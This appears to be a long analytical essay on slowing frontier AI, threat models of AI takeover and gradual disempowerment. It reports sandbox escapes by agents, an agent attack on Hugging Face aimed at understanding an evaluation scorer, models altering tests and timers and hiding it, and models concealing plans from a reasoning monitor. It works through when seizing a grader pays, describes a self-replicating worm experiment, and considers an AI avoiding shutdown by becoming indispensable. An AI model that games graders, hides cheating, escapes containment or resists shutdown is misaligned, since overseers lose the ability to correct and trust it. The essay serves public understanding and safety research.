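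Companies can act much faster than legislatures when they choose to. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. The pause in one kind of training lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

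The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

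That was useful work, and OpenAI might not have done it as thoroughly while training continued. But 11 days is less than a tenth of a four-month doubling time, so the pause gave everyone else little extra time to prepare. OpenAI also decided by itself when the danger had passed.

OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but the company can still use it for its own research, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

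Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause development. Until February 2026, it had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the new policy includes no promise to stop during a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

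### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Suppose two companies would both prefer to slow down together. If only one does, it loses customers and investors, and the other builds the dangerous system almost as soon. Each company therefore keeps going as long as it expects the other to, even if both think the pace is reckless.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement from the summer of 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier of AI development, because "today, the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so. It does not call for a pause. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the full text in *Import AI 467* and counts about 1,337 signatories from the AI companies. They included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

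In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The companies accepted the part of the plan that each can carry out alone. Evaluators would help outsiders learn about problems sooner, but they would not slow AI development unless someone acted on their findings.

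*We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) describes an open letter from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, asking people who work at the leading AI companies to consider leaving. The aim is partly to buy time for safer kinds of AI and for regulation to catch up. If enough of the best researchers left, progress might slow even without a law. But those most likely to leave are the ones most worried about safety, and AI is already taking over some of the work of those who stay.

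### The case against slowing down

President Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He considers the technology "almost completely good", though he also says people have to watch it and be careful. At his September meeting with Xi Jinping, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

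Competition with China is a strong reason against the United States slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that both countries can verify, because such an agreement need not change who is ahead. In an article by the progressive news site Common Dreams, Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, points out that China is also worried about the danger, and he calls giving up early on international policy "a loser attitude". However, China might not accept inspections.

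Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, implied in September that the industry doesn't need a joint slowdown, pointing to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a company can hold back a model when it sees a problem. Companies have good reason to do so when the problem would hurt their own customers, but less when the harm would fall on the whole world, because the company bears all the losses from the delay and gets only a small part of the benefit.

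Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has objected to secrecy more than to caution. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he said that anyone who wants safe AI should develop it in the open, not in a dark room. Openness would make it easier for outsiders to notice problems, but if a published model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can take back the copies. Huang also has a financial interest in fast AI growth, because Nvidia sells more chips when it happens, though he may still be right.

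Supporters of rapid progress also expect AI to cure diseases and find new sources of energy. If they are right, more people will die the longer these advances are delayed. A six-month pause that makes a takeover noticeably less likely would be easy to justify even to someone who expects enormous benefits, but a ban lasting decades would have to reduce the risk much more.

### What governments have agreed

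On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now the new term means the same as the old one. So the accord and several new government bodies, which have the new term in their names, don't necessarily deal only with superintelligence.

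The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal teams for this, work with independent auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, points out that voluntary commitments can still gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

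On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and to announce how it will stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending.

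If they meet these dates, the accord will have gone from signature to minimum standards in four months, compared with more than five years for the EU's rules. It could move so quickly because nobody had to pass a law, consult the public or agree on penalties. The companies also choose their own auditors. Even if an auditor finds a serious problem, the published commitments don't oblige the company to stop training.

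On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work so that the United States stays ahead in AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. By 16 October the force had started work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The 120 days, which is roughly how long the time horizon takes to double, end around mid-February 2027.

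Congress could do more than the president wants. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until the government has adopted safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. In November, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. But Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

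The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before the Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

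After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. He thinks that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Military competition therefore strengthens the argument from speed, because the human check that such an agreement protects is also the slowest part of the system.

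### A stolen model could end a pause

Even a company or government that wanted to stop might have waited too long. Christiano told Patel that if companies built very powerful AI and then delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that somebody would steal it or that the methods for building it would leak. He doubts that the companies' security is strong enough to prevent this.

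A company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for up to six months to fix a dangerous model and still be first. If the rival steals the model, the lead shrinks to almost nothing. The company then has to choose between carrying on with a model it thinks is unsafe and letting the rival carry on with the same one. thezvi adds that the rival may be even less able to use it safely.

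The theft of a model's weights is also permanent. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. *We're not ready*, an older forum post about pausing, warns that if a model's weights became widely available, nobody could rule out that further training would later make the model more dangerous. The post also expects security to take a long time to fix.

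Thezvi thinks it is impossible to keep a foreign government from stealing a model that runs on rented computers across much of the world, but thinks a company has at least some chance of protecting a model it uses only internally. Companies that worry about theft therefore have a reason to keep their best models to themselves, and doing so makes it harder for regulators to find out what those models can do.

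Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, before their models are worth so much to a thief. The slowdown would last until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when it matters most (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In the interview with Patel, he specifically wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect both their models and their research secrets.

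Thezvi thinks people worry far too much that any pause would let China catch up, even if the leading American companies paused for a substantial period. The worry also applies less to a pause now than to a later one, because a close race between today's models is less dangerous than one between superintelligences. The harder problem is that a pause now might not last long enough. If a company needs three years to protect itself against a foreign intelligence service, its rivals will overtake it unless they accept the same limits.

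On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to guard American leadership in AI against "compromise" and to coordinate cases against foreign governments and criminals who misuse the technology. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's impact remains to be seen. Prosecutors usually act after a theft, so they can deter some thieves but can't get a copied model back.

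### Governments can act quickly in an emergency

Governments act much faster in a crisis than in ordinary lawmaking, so the usual pace of legislation may be a poor guide to how quickly they could respond to AI. On 11 September 2001 the US aviation authority ordered every civilian aircraft to land, and controllers cleared the country's skies in about two and a half hours. If AI systems caused an obvious disaster, a government might order data centres to shut down just as quickly.

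However, the aviation authority had made most of the preparations beforehand. Controllers could see the aircraft on radar and talk to the pilots, the authority had the legal power to give the order, and pilots knew how to obey it. To shut down a dangerous AI in hours, a government would need to know where copies of it were running, have the authority to stop them, and have practised doing so. Legislatures can arrange all of this in advance, without knowing exactly what future models will be able to do. This is probably the best reply to the argument from speed, but most of the slow steps have to happen before the emergency.

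People also have to be able to recognise the emergency. In the second of his Hinton Lectures, Christiano described how an AI could confuse people about what was happening while a government tried to shut it down. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that "a person on the street" might not know whether the problem was the AI or a government or company abusing it. The AI could also recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. BetaKit reports that he thinks it could be hard to get enough people to agree to a shutdown, especially if the AI was disrupting their efforts to coordinate.

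A government would find it hardest to switch off an AI that hospitals, banks and armies already depended on. The shutdown would do immediate harm, which its opponents could cite. Switching off a model that only its developer was using would be much easier.

### Chips and data centres are hard to hide

Frontier AI runs on physical equipment that a government can find. xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, for example, draws about as much power as a large power station produces. Inspectors could count the chips at such sites, and officials could cut off the electricity. The United States already limits which chips China may buy, though it has licensed some sales, including sales of Nvidia's H200. Governments would therefore find it much easier to enforce a limit on large training runs than a limit on what people write or think.

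This leverage weakens as algorithms improve. If they keep cutting the computing power needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Inspectors would have to watch more and more small sites to enforce the same limit.

It also works better against training than against copies of a finished model. Clark describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada and Britain built a computer worm that runs an AI model on the machines it breaks into. The model was freely available, dated from 2025 and could run on a single chip. The worm detected a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited about 53 per cent of the weaknesses it detected, and copied itself after 88 per cent of its successful break-ins, so a complete attack worked about 37 per cent of the time. No company could cut off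 the worm's access to the model, because it ran the model on stolen computing power. The researchers gave it ready-made tools for much of the work, and its model was far weaker than today's best. A superintelligence would need much more hardware, at least at first, but the experiment shows that turning off the largest data centres might not be enough to stop it.

A pause can fail in other ways too. *We're not ready* warns that a campaign for a full pause could produce a partial one, in which some countries stop and researchers move to others. Governments might also ban large training runs but let companies keep improving algorithms and buying chips. If companies stopped training for a year while the world's stock of AI chips tripled, they could then immediately train models with three times as much compute. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so this would recover about two-thirds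 of the lost year's growth on a logarithmic scale.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centres across democratic countries so that no small group gains too much power. But this would also make a pause harder to enforce, because more governments would control the chips and have to agree to it.

### Could AI help institutions work faster?

AI might speed up governments as well as research. It could read every incident report overnight, draft a rule, find laws that conflict with it and predict how companies would try to evade it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building these tools now and to remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using them.

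OpenAI's September pause gives some evidence for this hope. In 11 days, the company's agents found several serious weaknesses and its staff fixed them. But AI is unusually well suited to finding security flaws, because people can check whether an agent got out of its sandbox more quickly than they can check whether a new law is wise.

The parts of government that involve people would also limit the speed-up. If a law takes two years, including six months of research and drafting, an AI that does this part ten times as fast cuts the total to about 18 and a half months. The other 18 months go on consulting the public, negotiating and voting. Legislators could shorten these stages, but people would then have less chance to object, and a law that few people accept is harder to enforce.

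Officials would also have to trust the AI. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. According to BetaKit, he thinks this adds another danger, because AI systems can obscure what they are doing. An untrustworthy AI adviser would be worse than a slow one, since it could lead officials to approve systems they were supposed to stop.

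MacAskill and Moorhouse think that good AI advisers could help significantly, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast people could make good decisions. They also argue that some decisions can't wait for trustworthy superintelligent advice. An agreement to share power, for instance, may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because a company or country with a decisive lead has much less reason to sign.

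## How might AI systems take control from people?

Institutions can still clean up after most accidents, such as oil spills, even if they react slowly. But an AI system might try to stop them if the clean-up would interfere with its goals. Paul Christiano gave three public lectures about this danger in Toronto in November 2026 as part of the Hinton Lectures, which Geoffrey Hinton hosts.

Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. In the transcript he and Wiblin published, he says that even Donald Trump could then no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

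Christiano (2023) told fellow researchers that his talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, would be "a little bit on the crazier end". AI companies have since seen some of the early steps in such a scenario happen in their own systems.

### From high scores to a takeover

His argument has five premises.

1. Developers train AI agents to get high scores.
2. The agents learn to get them in ways the developers did not intend, including cheating and lying.
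3. When developers penalise cheating, they sometimes teach agents to cheat more cleverly.
4. A more capable agent can do better still by controlling whatever judges its work.
5. People who could take that control away become obstacles, so the agent gains by deceiving or disabling them.

If such agents were also capable enough to defeat the people who tried to stop them, the result would be a takeover.

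None of this requires an AI to be conscious. A model "wants" a high score if reinforcement learning has trained it to act in ways that tend to produce one, even in situations its developers did not foresee.

Few people dispute the first premise, and there is good evidence for the second. Models sometimes get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's o3, for example, altered METR's timer so that a program only appeared to run faster. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a more worrying pattern to the political writer Yascha Mounk. Users report that coding models sometimes change the tests a program has to pass, apologise when challenged, and then do it again while hiding the change. User reports are weaker evidence than METR's controlled test, but they suggest that correcting a model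 doesn't always work.

### How penalties can teach concealment

Suppose a model cheats 100 times, 90 times openly and 10 times in a way that hides the evidence. A monitor catches 80 per cent of the open cheating and 10 per cent of the hidden cheating. Training then rewards the 18 open and 9 hidden attempts that the monitor missed, so a third of the rewarded cheating is hidden, compared with a tenth of the original cheating. If the model goes on to cheat in the rewarded proportions each time, hidden attempts make up 91 per cent of its cheating after three rounds, and the share the monitor catches falls from 73 per cent to 16 per cent.

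If a model learned to hide its cheating during training, a developer who counted only detected cheating might think the model had become honest. But training also rewards honest attempts, so the model could stop cheating before it learned to hide it. The outcome depends on how often honest attempts succeed and how well the monitor detects hidden cheating.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which an AI learned to conceal its plans to cheat. A second model read the reasoning that the AI wrote down before acting, and the researchers penalised the AI when this reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the AI still cheated at a significant rate but no longer wrote down its plans.

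Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argued that if AI systems learn to behave in ways that hide a risk, the warning signs could be confusing and ambiguous. A fall in recorded cheating is ambiguous in this way, because the systems may be cheating less or hiding it better.

### When does it pay to control the judge?

Suppose an agent gains one point for passing a task, gets nothing for failing, and loses one point if someone catches it interfering with the grading. If it would pass honestly with probability *p*, and interference would succeed with probability *q*, interfering gives a better expected score when *q* is greater than (1 + *p*)/2. Interference therefore has to work more than 95 per cent of the time to be worthwhile on an easy task that the agent passes 90 per cent of the time, but only more than 60 per cent of the time on a hard task that it passes 20 per cent of the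 time.

More capable models can pass more tasks honestly, so they have less reason to interfere. But companies then give them harder tasks, and their greater ability also makes interference more likely to succeed.

The agent gains more if its control lasts. If people have a 10 per cent chance each day of discovering the interference and undoing it, the control lasts ten days on average. If the agent can reduce that chance to 1 per cent by misleading them, it lasts 100 days. The people who could intervene therefore become obstacles, even though the agent began with no hostility towards them.

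The calculation assumes that the agent cares about its later scores. Developers often score each task separately, so a model might learn to care only about the present task and have no use for control after that task ends. Nobody knows which kind of motive much more capable models will develop when trained on tasks that last for months.

According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton expects AI systems to develop the subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, because these help with many other goals. For example, an AI trying to cure a disease can do more with extra computers, and it can't continue if someone switches it off.

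### What happened at Hugging Face

The closest real case is the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports about it on 26 August. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

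METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Stolen answers help with only one test, whereas an agent that understands the scorer may be able to get high marks without solving the problems at all. The motive METR describes therefore fits Christiano's argument better than ordinary cheating would. The agents also ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation.

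According to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. People could also still stop them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

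Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks the public has badly misunderstood the incident. He told Mounk that OpenAI had switched off its safety controls for the test, which he considers a reasonable way to find out what a model can do. He compares it to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. He blames a badly designed test environment and says the words "incompetence and negligence" come to mind.

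He also points out that the agents were all the same program, working on many problems at once. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 700 independent decisions to attack. But if companies later run millions of copies of a program, something that leads one copy to misbehave could affect many others.

### Why might AI systems win?

To take control, an AI system would need to be capable enough, and Christiano expects that capability to arrive soon because AI may take over AI research. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that within six months of fully automating this research, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the transformer. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

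According to Infobae, Christiano said in his lectures that AI now does about 40 per cent of the jobs in a Center for AI Safety test acceptably, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year ago. The test uses freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. Over two months, he also raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, though he has little confidence in the data behind it. Freelance customers say what they want, so success at these jobs doesn't show that an AI could outmanoeuvre a government.

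He and others expect AI to have several advantages, starting with numbers. A government has to recruit and train each official or soldier separately, but anyone with enough chips can copy a trained AI. Hinton points out that copies can also share what they learn almost instantly. Speed would add to this advantage. If an AI worked at 50 times human speed, it could do ten working weeks of planning while the people watching it slept for eight hours.

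Coordination is also easier for copies of one program than for human conspirators, who have to find one another and risk being informed on. Copies that respond to the same situation in the same way may avoid both problems. But they would share weaknesses, so investigators who caught one copy could learn how to detect or mislead the rest. About 500 of OpenAI's agents did not join the attack on Hugging Face, so even copies given closely related tasks don't all do the same thing.

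AI systems could also persuade people to help them. They would not need to win over a majority if they could keep the public divided, as Christiano fears, or recruit a few people with access to important systems.

Hacking is the advantage with the clearest evidence. According to BetaKit, Christiano thinks AI is already good at complex attacks on businesses and governments. A successful attack could give an AI more computers to run on and information about the people trying to stop it. Defenders will use AI too, but Kaplan says that when Hugging Face tried to use OpenAI's software to investigate the attack it had suffered, the software refused. Its safety controls evidently couldn't distinguish the victim of an attack from an attacker.

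Christiano's list also includes drones, robots and new weapons. An AI's greatest weakness today is probably that it depends on people for physical work, such as running power stations and replacing broken chips. If it got rid of those people too early, it would soon stop working. But by Christiano's definition, an AI could be in control without getting rid of anybody, because people could keep running the power stations while AI made the real decisions at the companies they worked for.

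### Why not switch it off?

People would hesitate to switch off an AI that hospitals, banks and armies already depended on. If officials think a takeover would be 100 times as bad as a shutdown, they should shut the AI down once they think the chance of a takeover is above 1 per cent. If growing dependence makes a shutdown ten times as harmful, that threshold rises to 10 per cent. An AI that wanted to stay on could therefore make shutdown less likely without using force, either by becoming more useful, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027's "race" ending, or by keeping the evidence against it weak. A habit of concealment learned in training would also make shutdown less likely, because it would weaken that evidence.

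Competition also makes it harder to give up AI. BetaKit reports that Christiano sees risks in doing so while other companies and countries keep using it. For example, an army that switches off its AI systems may be defenceless against one that keeps using them.

The people with authority to intervene may also be able to do so only when it is too late. A commenter on Christiano's statement quotes OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which lets the board's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Christiano now sits on that committee. Another commenter argues that the power to halt releases would not prevent the worst outcomes, because most of the danger comes from training a model and running it inside the company.

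thezvi thinks many people will disagree with Christiano mainly about whether an incident like the one in July could grow until nobody could recover from it. In the podcast with Patel, Christiano imagined the same incident with a far more capable model, which he called GPT-10. Thezvi adds that a company might not be able to afford to undo what such a model had done, or might not survive the attempt.

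### How likely is a takeover?

Christiano put the chance of superintelligence in the coming year at about one in three if developers did not slow down, and the chance of losing control in that year at nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. In the lectures he said that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. All of these are subjective opinions, as he says himself, because he has no model for calculating them and no similar events to compare them with.

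The figures are roughly consistent. If the possibility of a slowdown reduces the overall chance of superintelligence within a year from one in three to one in five, a 10 per cent risk of losing control means that control fails in half the cases where superintelligence arrives, which matches the coin flip. All of the numbers are his, so their consistency doesn't show that they are correct.

He also told the audience that AI was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for AI to be the likelier cause, each listener's chance of dying in an AI accident would have to be at least about one in five. In September he had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 15 per cent over three years, so the claim makes sense only if a good deal of the risk comes later, as he says it does.

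Christiano's estimates used to be lower and his dates later. Patel reported in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023) that Christiano gave very powerful AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. In *My views on "doom"*, published in April 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent.

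Hinton estimated in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Hinton was alarmed by how soon Christiano thinks a takeover could happen, and planned to pass the warning on to a group of government leaders. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, told Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that his probability of doom was 25 per cent. Turner thinks technical work on alignment is going better than expected.

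In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everybody will almost certainly die. They say that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training rewards behaviour, but nobody can look inside a model and choose the goals that produce that behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence might similarly pursue something that went along with good behaviour during training but has nothing to do with human welfare. Even with no hostility towards people, it could then use up the resources they need to live.

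| Estimate | Event | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | Nearly certain | Somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 50% | Developers take the fastest and easiest route |
| Turner | "Doom" | 25% | – |
| Christiano, April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | – |
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction within thirty years | 10–20% | – |
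| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% | – |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% | – |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence, but they do not say this will probably happen by 2030. Ryan Greenblatt's median estimate for AI that outperforms all humans at their jobs is about 2033. Someone who accepted both his dates and their pessimism should therefore think a takeover by 2030 has less than a 50% chance of happening.

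According to a commenter on his statement, Christiano used to be the main optimist among alignment researchers and Yudkowsky the main pessimist. They still disagree about how much careful work can achieve. Christiano thinks existing fixes are promising but partial, and that slowing down could bring the risk well below 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers could not learn from the first serious failure with a superintelligence, because it would also be the last. If an alignment method kept working on several generations of more capable models, including in situations designed to tempt them into misbehaving, that would count against the near-certainty Yudkowsky and Soares express in their book. It would not be conclusive, because a model able to take over might behave differently from one that knew it couldn't.

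### Do AI systems have goals at all?

Kaplan rejects the idea that AI systems have independent goals or intentions. He puts human extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow, and thinks people worry about it mainly because of science fiction. He does think AI products can be dangerous, and compares them to a toy that a child might choke on, which the maker should have tested properly.

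Christiano's argument requires only that an AI's behaviour keep producing the same result when circumstances change, whether or not the AI has intentions. A chess program may have no intentions, yet it can find another way to win if its opponent blocks the first. People would have a control problem if an AI kept finding new ways to influence its grader after they had blocked the old ones.

Researchers could test Kaplan's account of the July incident by running the same kind of evaluation in a properly isolated environment with the safety controls on. If the agents simply did their tasks, he would be right that the incident was mainly a failure of testing. Negligence would be a much less satisfactory explanation if the agents kept looking for ways around the grading.

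### Does cheating on tests lead to seizing power?

Dwarkesh Patel accepts that models cheat but doubts that this leads to a takeover. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Greenblatt argued about whether reward hacking like that in the Hugging Face attack would extend to superintelligences teaming up to take over the world. An agent that breaks into a company to raise its score has done something serious, but it would need a much larger goal before it tried to overthrow a government. Patel doubts the last two premises, that controlling the judge leads an agent to treat people as obstacles and to keep going.

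Thezvi, who is sympathetic to Christiano, lists several ways the process could stop. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in controlling the computers. It might decide that a takeover was too risky, or come to want reward in some broader sense that didn't require a takeover. People might also notice the problem while they could still fix it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding exercises where cheating was possible. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in unrelated situations, and sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable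 in these exercises, it still cheated, but most of the misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared.

The experiment weakens the simplest form of Patel's doubt, because the model did much more than cheat on its exercises. It also shows that developers can sometimes stop the misbehavior from spreading. Neither result shows whether a model would try to keep power once it had a perfect score. To find out, researchers could let agents gain control of their grader in a sealed test and see what they do next. If the agents stopped there, or gave control back when asked, that would support Patel's doubt. If they used their control to make later correction harder, they would be taking the step that was missing in July.

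### Does more capability mean more power?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different step, the one from capability to power. They understand power as an AI's ability to change the world around it. A highly capable system with no access to money, machinery or the internet has little power, and people decide what access to give it. They argue that a system has to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. They recommend giving each system only the permissions it needs, monitoring what it does, and building in ways to stop it.

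They therefore reject the assumption that a misaligned AI, even an extremely capable one, would get far enough to defeat people. Their account reasonably describes how hospitals and banks adopt technology. It is less clear whether it also describes AI companies, which give their newest systems a good deal of access for research, often before outsiders know the systems exist.

The July incident weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the agents got access that nobody had meant to give them. An AI that is good enough at hacking can turn capability into power without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI isolated the agents poorly and that better engineering would have contained them.

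To test whether limits on access can contain a capable system, a company could give each new model the same time and computing power to escape from the company's best-defended environment, and let outsiders record the results. OpenAI's agents escaped from their environment during the September pause, and the company then fixed the flaws they had found. People can keep a capable system's power limited if later models fail to escape as defences improve, but limits on access won't be enough by themselves if each generation finds a new way out faster than engineers can close the old ones.

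## How could people lose control without an AI takeover?

People could lose control by handing their work and decisions to AI systems that behave exactly as intended, or because a few people use obedient systems to seize power. A secure sandbox doesn't prevent either, since it only protects people from an AI that tries to get out.

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that this can happen without any AI system seeking power. Machines only have to become a better choice than people for almost every role in society, from running businesses to making art and keeping people company.

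### When institutions stop needing people

Institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A religion or a style of music needs people to pass it on. People can refuse to cooperate with an institution that needs them, which gives them some influence even where they can't vote.

Strikes and resignations lose their force once AI can do the work. People also lose influence as customers if their wages shrink and more of the spending comes from companies buying chips and electricity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a severe version of this process, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Nobody intends the result, and many organisations contribute to it, so there is no single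 organisation for a regulator to stop.

Ideas that harm the people who hold them usually have some trouble spreading, because people abandon them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such ideas circulating with much less human involvement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper's editors let an assistant choose the stories, and the paper becomes cheaper and more popular than its rivals. The assistant's criteria for choosing stories then spread to other papers, even though a human editor approves every page.

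A state that automates its offices, police and army needs less cooperation from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state also gets most of its money from taxing AI profits, it has little incentive to make sure citizens are represented.

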